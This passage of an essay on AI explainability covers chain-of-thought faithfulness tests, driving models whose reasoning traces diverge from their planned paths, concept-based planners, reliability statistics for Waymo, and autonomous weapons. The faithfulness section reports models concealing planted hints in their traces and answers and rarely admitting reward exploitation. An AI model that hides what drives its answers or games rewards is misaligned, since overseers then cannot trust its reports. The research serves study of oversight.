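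His argument also applies less well to reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. The model reads this trace while it produces the answer, so the trace can be part of the process, but experiments are needed to show whether it is.

### Planting a hint

The most common experiment tests whether a trace acknowledges something that is known to have affected the answer. It works as follows:

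1. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

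If a model switches 40 answers and acknowledges the hint in ten of the traces, the rate is 25%. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that rate in 2025 for their own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised the rates a little, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of their traces.

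Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They also depended on the type of hint:

| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
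|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures do not show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and thinks that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The figures also depend on the judge. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the trace depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method, which searched for key phrases first and used other language models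 for the unclear cases, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the trace. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a model that has learned to keep its answers short would produce the same pattern. Either way, an investigator who can read the trace would learn far more than a passenger who reads one sentence on a screen.

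The method checks for only one planted influence, so a trace that acknowledges the hint may still be wrong about everything else. Hints that point to wrong answers may also be unusually easy to notice. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. And a hint is a sentence that the model can quote, whereas a driving model may react to something nobody has put into words, such as a dark band across the road.

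### Cars that state their reasons

Some experimental driving models now write a reasoning trace before they plan a path. The best known, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short trace, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. Earlier datasets explained decisions with vague reasons, such as sunny weather, or with events that had not happened yet, so the model's training examples link each decision to something visible at the time. Later in training, NVIDIA rewarded the model for better reasoning and for paths that agreed with it.

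NVIDIA reports that the model plans up to 12% better in difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths. The later stage improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. The model responds in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for road tests.

But a model's stated reasoning can agree with its action without having caused it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model's reasoning trace gives the tree as the reason for changing lanes. If the trace is faithful, the car should go straight on if researchers edit the tree out of the image. Likewise, if they replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the trace, the car should turn right.

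Foutter and colleagues compared versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after the last stage of training, and a person judged the reasoning traces for 200 scenes. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to score whether a trace fits the scene, its own earlier steps and the planned path, and used the score as a reward in training the driving model. Their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than with the best existing method for aligning reasoning with actions. The driving model was also 1.6 times as responsive to unusual changes in a scene as a leading existing model. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent traces while computing its path in some other way.

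The most direct evidence comes from Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They collected 1,000 unusual scenarios, such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather, and used them to compare the steering and acceleration that models stated in their reasoning traces with the paths they planned. They also tested the models when the path planner could not use the reasoning. The table shows results for the four models designed for driving. Higher scores are better, and a simplified version of the human driver's actions scored 5.93.

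| Model | Scenarios where every stated action matched the path | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Removing the Alpamayo models' reasoning traces hardly changed their driving, and turning the traces into nonsense made it only moderately worse. These models are successors to the one NVIDIA described in 2025, so the results may not apply exactly to that model. But its 37% improvement over an earlier stage of training is compatible with frequent disagreement between its reasoning and its driving.

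Agreement between a model's words and its actions proves little, as OneVL shows. A separate part of OneVL writes its text, and the path comes from internal calculations made before the text exists, so the words cannot affect the driving. (For this model, the last column leaves out those internal calculations.) OneVL's words still matched its actions more often than the other three models' words did, presumably because both depend on the same images.

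Wagner and colleagues conclude that traces are more trustworthy for audits than people assume. When a model's stated action and its path disagreed, the stated action was usually better. For eight of the ten models they tested, a simple program that carried out the stated actions drove better than the model itself. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which drove best and whose stated actions were usually worse than their paths. The overall result is a good reason to build cars that obey the text, but not to accept the text as an explanation of what a car did. If the trace reads "slow down" and the car speeds up, an investigator learns what the car should have done but not why it did something else.

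Two papers from November 2026 suggest that the link between a system's language and its driving depends on the design. *GridDriver* ran a language-based planner on a research vehicle and found that changing the language influenced the planned path, although the reasoning was not always consistent or well grounded in the scene. *Seeing Is Not Steering* keeps the language model outside a fixed planner, limits it to facts about the scene that people can check independently, and measures how these facts change the paths the planner considers.

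### A driving model that has to use named concepts

The robotaxi company Motional and MIT developed CW-Net, a system that does not use written reasoning. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes it, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

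*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display indicated that the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, although there was none.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. An emergency braking system had been stopping the car, and MIT AeroAstro says the planner's own path would have led to a collision. The safety driver became more careful around the cyclist as a result. Anyone who had only watched the car would have thought it handled cyclists well. In an online study, the explanations also helped non-experts predict a car's behaviour. Tomov says the planner's driving performance differs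 from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

The display near the cone was useful because it apparently described the planner correctly, even though it was wrong about the road. CW-Net in effect gives answers from a fixed set, except that these answers also help determine what the car does. It does not need to understand the safety driver, who worked out what the concepts meant for the next encounter with a cyclist.

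The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to path. A neural network detects the concepts, so CW-Net cannot explain why it detected a stopped vehicle when the road was empty. The concept names may also be misleading. In the image tests described earlier, a model classified pictures accurately even when its concepts were random words. Engineers would have to check that "close to cyclist" responds to cyclists and carries no other information that the planner uses.

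### Whether greater intelligence would help

If the third premise is right about today's machines, general AI might solve the problem. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects it within years, and his co-founder Shane Legg has long put the chance of a minimal version by 2028 at about 50%. Both forecasts imply that today's models are not yet general AI.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for some of its decisions, even a superintelligent machine could not give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that considers 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all 100 facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Mentioning only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

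Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model and its data, and concludes that some decisions have no complete account shorter than the original. A machine could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes make worse decisions.

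The mortgage example is less of a dilemma than it seems. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher and everything else had stayed the same. This explanation mentions only one of the 100 facts and claims nothing false about the rest. It can be exactly true, and the bank can confirm it by rerunning the network with the higher income. Yampolskiy counts omission as inaccuracy, but according to Miller, people expect explanations to leave things out.

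The theorem also shows only that some strings cannot be compressed, while he needs this to be true of a particular machine's decisions. Boniol and colleagues recoded five aircraft collision-avoidance tables more compactly without changing any of the advice. Real decision logic can therefore be compressed without loss, though a person may not be able to understand the compressed form.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when someone needs an account of the whole model. A regulator cannot safely ignore what a summary leaves out, because the omissions may include the dangerous cases. Many true statements about when a car brakes for bags would not reveal whether it stops for two people carrying a mirror. A complete account of a large driving network might be nearly as large as the network itself.

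He also argues that people would not understand some explanations, even accurate ones. His chess example suggests one way around this. A program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a player who could never have found the sequence may still be able to check it. Most driving decisions can't be proved right in this way, because nobody can list everything other road users might do.

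Human beings are the best evidence that general intelligence does not guarantee faithful explanations. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which people with surgically separated brain hemispheres made up reasons for actions they had already taken. Results for current models also support this. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness, and Alpamayo 2 was the best driver of the four, but its driving matched its own words least often.

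Greater intelligence could even make false explanations harder to detect. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a lie to what a particular person knows and can understand. A good explanation is also tailored to its listener, so the van driver could not tell from a fluent, well-chosen answer whether it was true. To check it, someone would still have to rerun the recorded scene without the bag.

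## The argument that proven reliability is enough

Anyone who wants to know whether a driverless car's explanations are true has to run experiments on the car. Several philosophers think people should put that effort into measuring how safely it drives. Their argument goes like this:

1. What matters about a safety-relevant system is how much harm it causes or prevents, compared with the alternatives.
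2. People can measure this without explaining the system's outputs.
3. Some opaque systems are more reliable than any explainable alternative.
4. So people may use those systems, and should use them where the alternatives would do more harm.

A manufacturer might have to choose between a pedestrian detector that gives faithful explanations but misses 20 pedestrians in 100,000 and one that gives no explanations but misses only five. Choosing the first for its explanations means accepting 15 more misses in every 100,000, and the people hit as a result would be unlikely to think the explanations justified that choice.

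Rudin would answer that such choices are rarer than people assume. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. But for cars that drive by camera, nobody has yet shown that an interpretable model can match the best opaque ones, so the third premise is plausible there. Whether the argument succeeds then depends mostly on how well people can measure reliability.

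### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical version of the argument in 2019. According to Buijsman, London thinks it is wrong to rank explainability above accuracy where people know little about the underlying causes, because doing so will leave some patients undiagnosed and give others needless tests.

Doctors have used many treatments that they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than 50 years, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases doctors had good evidence that the drug worked.

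Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who took neither. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval, although each had a theory behind it.

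London does not extend this to every field. Structural engineers can explain why an arch carries a load, and their calculations are reliable because the explanation is correct. Driving falls between structural engineering and medicine. Engineers can calculate how far a car travels before it stops on wet asphalt, but they have no comparable theory of what a pedestrian looks like or will do next. By London's reasoning, an opaque pedestrian detector would therefore be easier to justify than an opaque calculation of stopping distance.

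London sees no fault in the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death, as long as nobody uses it to decide who needs treatment. He would approve a model only for the exact task it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. For a car, the equivalent is a strict operational design domain.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and a system that doctors ignore does not help patients. Buijsman makes a similar point about human oversight. Neither reply applies directly to a driverless car, which brakes without a person's approval.

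But without that person, nobody is there to catch a mistake either. Blackman reviewed the medical debate and found the case against opaque algorithms convincing where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. A driverless car is closer to the autonomous case, so London's argument supports its makers less than it supports the makers of a diagnostic aid.

### Reliabilism and its indicators

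The argument rests on a view philosophers call reliabilism, which holds that trust in an output is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it. People trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI in 2021 under the name "computational reliabilism". In an example that Buijsman quotes, doctors may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. Computational reliabilism "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

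Reliability here means more than a good test score. Durán looks for several kinds of indicator, which an assessor of a driving system might apply as follows:

- Formal methods: can engineers prove that the software never commands more than a certain speed?
- Metrics: what share of pedestrians does it detect, by day and by night?
- Expert competence: do people who know the field think that the inputs are relevant to the decision?
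- Research culture: do other teams repeat the tests and publish failures?

The third indicator rules out some models that do well in tests. Buijsman's example is a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well, experts would reject it because the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of crime.

This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than a simple appeal to accuracy, but it also brings back part of the problem of opacity. Experts can reject the face program because they know its only input is a face, but they can't reject a driving network on the same grounds, since camera images contain what a driver needs to know. The network might still use something else in those images, as the chest X-ray networks did when they relied on printed text. To apply the expert indicator properly, someone has to find out what the network uses.

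Krishnan takes a similar view of justification in *Against Interpretability*. For discrimination, she thinks people can compare a model's results for different groups and correct any unfair difference without looking inside the model. A car maker could likewise test whether its detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot. The method works well for groups that someone thought to test, but it would not reveal that the detector misses people carrying large mirrors if nobody had thought to test for them.

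Buijsman points out that being justified in believing an output differs from being justified in acting on it. If a detector is right 999 times in 1,000, a person has good grounds to believe it when it reports a clear road. But a car making ten such judgments a minute would average one error every 100 minutes. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an error and on the standard of risk that applies.

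### The comparison with human drivers

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people apply a double standard when they expect algorithms to be more transparent than human decision-makers. Erasmus and colleagues cite them, along with London, for the view that opaque AI poses no special problem because human decisions raise similar problems. A driving examiner judges a learner by watching them drive for less than an hour, and does not ask how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist.

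The examiner does not need to ask because people are alike in many ways. Everyone knows before the test begins that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. Nobody has that background knowledge about a neural network, which can make mistakes that examiners do not test learners for. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway.

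A learner driver with a strange blind spot also endangers only the people near one car, whereas a network's blind spot is present in every car with the same software. Both differences are reasons to require more of the machine than of the learner. They do not show that the additional requirement has to be an explanation, since a much longer driving test might be enough, and to that extent Zerilli and colleagues are right.

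People may also apply a double standard to harm itself. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, observes that about 115 Americans a day die on average in crashes involving human-driven cars, mostly without making the news. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with a driver who is better than they are. If Slotkin is right, public reaction is a poor measure of which system does more harm, and an argument based on harm must rely on crash statistics.

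### Aircraft collision avoidance as a test case

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that bad results have no significant consequences, as when a website shows someone the wrong advertisement. The second is thorough study and validation in real use. They think aircraft collision avoidance needs no explanation, but it can only meet the second condition.

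They list TCAS II among systems that work without human intervention, which is not quite right for airliners. It gives instructions that, in most aircraft, the pilots carry out. Over southern Germany in 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was descending on the instructions of its own TCAS, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Aviation rules now require crews to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. Crews have seconds to act, so the system is useful only if they obey it without asking for reasons.

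When incidents or simulations revealed a problem with TCAS II, its designers revised the hand-written rules and had to check that the revision had not caused problems elsewhere. For ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US aviation regulator replaced such rules with a computed table. If the table produced too many needless alerts, engineers could raise the penalty for an alert and compute a new table.

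The engineers tested candidate tables on very large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. They compared the tables' collision risk and alert rates with those of TCAS II, studied the cases in which a table did badly, adjusted the model or penalties, and tested again. Flight trials followed. In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the requirements for the airliner version, which authorities can use to approve equipment.

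In 2015, another team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, worked out mathematically which advice is safe in which positions, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared their results with a development version of the table and found situations where the two conflicted. Random simulations can miss such situations if they are rare.

Collision avoidance therefore supports the argument less than it appears to. When Doshi-Velez and Kim published their paper in 2017, the system with decades of service was TCAS II, which has readable rules. Even for the ACAS X table, engineers had much more than a record of success, because they could read the model behind it and check every entry. The neural networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table are the truly opaque version, and researchers have simulations of them but no comparable record in service.

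The condition also creates a problem for new systems, which cannot be validated in real use until people are already using them. The makers of ACAS X dealt with this partly by comparing it with a trusted predecessor in simulation, but the makers of the first driverless cars had no driverless predecessor to compare them with.

### How many trouble-free miles are enough

Statistics can show how much a clean record proves. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

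(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 drives without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is called the 95% upper bound. The engineer cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

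A death makes the proof take longer but does not rule it out. The table extends the calculation using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting rare events.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Proving that the cars are better than human drivers can take far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites two estimates of the miles needed. RAND, the research institute where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated 5 billion to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate, and the driving-technology company Mobileye estimated 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticises the models behind these estimates for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But Kalra and Paddock's main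 conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. They found that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

Such tests cannot realistically show that a system meets aviation's strictest standard, a rate below one failure per billion hours. Engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours.

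Engineers reach such low rates by reasoning about the design. If one flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and a second fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can measure the first figure in tests, but the claim that the failures are unrelated comes from knowing how the computers work. Two copies of the same neural network do not provide this protection, because they will make the same mistake on the same scene. At failure rates this low, the second premise is false for a system that people can judge only by its record.

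### Waymo's record

Cars do not have to meet a standard of one failure per billion hours, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has a large enough record to test the argument. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault.

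| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's mileage does not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths, even though it is very close to the 275 million miles in the calculation. The calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national death rate also covers country roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison excludes motorways.

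The evidence is strong for serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58. Even if the low count was partly luck, the same statistics would put the expected number at no more than about eight, which is 86% fewer than for human drivers. Human drivers have such crashes often enough that a large difference can show up within a few hundred million miles.

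The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reached a more modest but still favourable result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

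Neither comparison covers all driving conditions. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, and its figures do not adjust for the time of day. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the comparisons show that Waymo does better than the current mix of drivers, but not that it matches a competent and careful driver.

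For most other companies, there is too little public data to support the second premise. American rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. A regulator who accepted reliability in place of explanation would at least have to require companies to publish both their crashes and their mileage.

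Waymo, which has the best evidence for the argument, does not treat its record as sufficient. It says that the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it judges each software release by its safety case before putting it on the road. It thus uses the crash record as a check on other methods.

### New software and unfamiliar conditions

The 3/n formula assumes that every trial tests the same system under similar conditions. Car makers keep changing their software, so a long series of related systems may have driven the 271 million miles, with the latest covering only a small part of the distance.

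Waymo's fleet is now large enough to reduce this problem. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company had data on just over 220 million miles up to March and added about 17 million a month in the following quarter. Human drivers would have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every five million miles. If a new release drove 14 million miles without such a crash, this would therefore be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than a month. But the test happens on public roads, after the release has begun to carry passengers.

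Showing that a release is as good as its predecessor is much harder. Waymo's combined record is about one such crash per 90 million miles, so the new release would need to drive some 270 million miles without one, which would take 16 months. The company would probably have changed the software again by then.

Long-run averages can also hide a recent decline in safety. If a software release had doubled Waymo's injury rate since March, its overall advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. There is no sign that this happened. An analyst who looked at the latest miles separately would notice such a change, but someone who read only the overall figure might not.

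Defenders of the argument can reply that evidence carries over from one version to the next, because developers keep recordings of difficult scenes and run each new version on all of them. This reply holds for the recorded scenes, but retraining may have changed the network's response to others. Engineers can compare every entry in the ACAS Xu table before and after a change, whereas they can compare a retrained network with its predecessor only on the scenes they have. Drug companies have an easier task because the drug they sell contains the same molecule as the one they tested.

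Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across a third of the city. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they could go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars stood with hazard lights flashing, several of them at the same junctions.

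Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash, and nobody was hurt, which is reassuring evidence about collisions. But millions of earlier miles could not have revealed the bottleneck, because it appeared only when many cars needed help at once. The cars were not independent trials, since each car's difficulty made the next car's worse. Someone who knew how the cars and the remote staff worked together could have predicted the problem without any road testing.

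London also has a partial answer to this. He wants developers to look for the limits beyond which a model's accuracy breaks down, test the model on data from many settings, and keep auditing it in use. A city-wide power cut is easy to simulate, but somebody has to think of it first, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's worry about incompleteness remains. A driverless taxi can at least stop when it encounters something unfamiliar, which limits the harm while its makers learn.

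### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are a harder case for this argument because they kill people even when they work properly. Autonomous weapons are those that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reports that both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Defense Department treat explainability as a relevant factor in developing and using such weapons, but he thinks they overrate it.

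Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and guns that defend ships against missiles select targets mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers can use these weapons responsibly if they know when the weapons work and when they do not. For Wood, this predictability is what matters, and it does not require soldiers to know why a weapon does what it does.

He extends the point to opaque AI. If a weapon operates with no human supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. If a person does supervise it, that person may have only seconds to decide. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the machine's error, and a full one would take too long to read. Commanders may also feel tempted to assign people who barely know the system, assuming that anyone can follow its explanations. Wood would keep explanations mainly for the engineers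 who design weapons and investigate their failures.

Instead of explanation, Wood recommends close human-machine teams, modelled on soldiers who work with dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, yet its handler can predict what it will do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including one for when Buddy suspects there is food and another for when Buddy knows there is. An animal psychologist who had never met Buddy might be better than Wood at explaining how dogs behave, but worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

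By Beisbart's test, such a handler understands the dog to some extent, because he can say what it would do in slightly different circumstances. Wood is therefore arguing for a practical understanding that people gain by experience. He also requires more than a low failure rate. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 uses is much safer with a handler who can tell when the error is coming.

The comparison with dogs has limits, however. A handler may work with one dog for years without its behavior changing suddenly, whereas a software update can change how thousands of copies of a weapon behave on the same day. Wood sets aside weapons that keep learning during use, but ordinary updates would also make part of a handler's experience out of date.

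Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter aircraft in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, and argues that an explainable algorithm would not have addressed these failures. The case shows that explainability is not sufficient for safety. But it is little evidence about whether explanations would help with a system that nobody could explain, because the ship's system could be explained.

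The law professor Scott Sullivan argues the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The laws of war require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target. In Sullivan's view, a commander who does not know why a system selected a target can hardly make the honest and reasonable judgment that these duties require.

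Sullivan notes that official policy has moved away from explainability. NATO's first AI strategy listed it as a principle, but the revised version set no specific goals for it. A declaration that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023 does not mention explainability. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation, which concern how developers build a model rather than why the model selects a target.

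The Red Cross's position is closer to Wood's than their dispute suggests. In 2021, the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This requirement concerns the weapon's effects, so a predictable weapon might meet much of it even if no one could interpret its neural network.

Wood's argument works best where people can check whether the weapon was right. Engineers can test whether a missile hits a radar station on a range as often as they can afford. They can't test in the same way whether a system correctly identifies civilians who have taken a direct part in the fighting. According to the US Navy's handbook, international law doesn't define direct participation, so there is no agreed list of right answers to compare with the system's output. Nor is there a correct figure for how many civilian deaths would be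 justified by destroying a bridge. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for such judgments, so a claim that the system makes them reliably has no clear meaning.

Even where right answers exist, an army may never learn them. A taxi company usually hears about an injured pedestrian, but after an air strike there may be nobody left who can say who was in the building. Enemies will also study the weapon and try to deceive it, so its past success predicts its future success less well than a taxi's does. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials said that an AI system had raised the number of targets they could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. If 1% were wrong, the system would pick out more than one wrong target a day on average. Checking 100 targets for ten minutes each would take one person nearly 17 hours.

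## Reasons to require an explanation

Waymo can count its taxis' crashes, which nobody can do with the errors of a weapon that has to judge who is a civilian. Anyone who still wants explanations from a driverless taxi with a good crash record has to say what those explanations would add. They might expose faults that tests missed, help people work with the machine, prevent repeat accidents, or give injured people something they are owed.

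### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case on incompleteness, arguing that engineers have a reason to want explanations wherever they can't specify the task completely. Nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail, so some faults will get through any set of tests. If engineers can find out what the software responds to, they can judge whether it is likely to cope with situations they never tested.

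The need for an explanation depends on what the engineers want to know. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, they have a list of sensor inputs that might make a car leave the road by 10 cm, and they can test every input on it. But they may also want to know whether the car drives safely in cities, which they can't test exhaustively because no list covers every situation.

In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car repeatedly mistaking a low, unusually yellow moon for an amber traffic light. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, the driver could feel the car slowing, but only gently. Business Insider reported that other owners said their cars had misread billboards and Burger King signs.

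The moon looks about as wide as a 30 cm traffic-light lens 33 metres away. At motorway speed, a car would pass a real light at that distance in little more than a second, while the moon would look the same size for miles. If engineers had known that the detector relied on colour and shape and ignored whether the light was getting closer, they could have predicted that it might mistake the moon or a yellow sign for a traffic light, even if neither was in their tests.

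A sceptic can reply that ordinary driving exposed this fault without any explanation. Buijsman accepts that the pattern of mistakes was enough to diagnose it. Engineers could then add pictures of the moon to the training and test data. A heat map would not have revealed the fault earlier, because somebody would first have had to think of showing the detector a moon. Only an explanation of the whole detector could have done that, and nobody can yet produce a complete one for a driving network.

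The CW-Net test with a cyclist is better evidence for Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument. A separate emergency brake kept stopping the car, so only the explanation on the display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. Even an incomplete explanation can therefore reveal a fault in a car that passes its test.

That is a good reason to look for explanations, but a weaker reason to ban a car without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanation as one of several ways to make such gaps visible. A manufacturer can also randomly vary scenes in simulation, or add an emergency brake that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the network.

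### When accurate advice does not improve decisions

Defenders of opaque systems usually appeal to results. Buijsman argues that results also give them a reason to want explanations:

1. What matters is the quality of the final decision, which in high-stakes settings a person usually makes.
2. People who cannot tell when a system is wrong will reject good advice or follow bad advice.
3. A more accurate system may therefore leave the final decisions no better, or even make them worse.
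4. Good explanations help people tell when the system is wrong.
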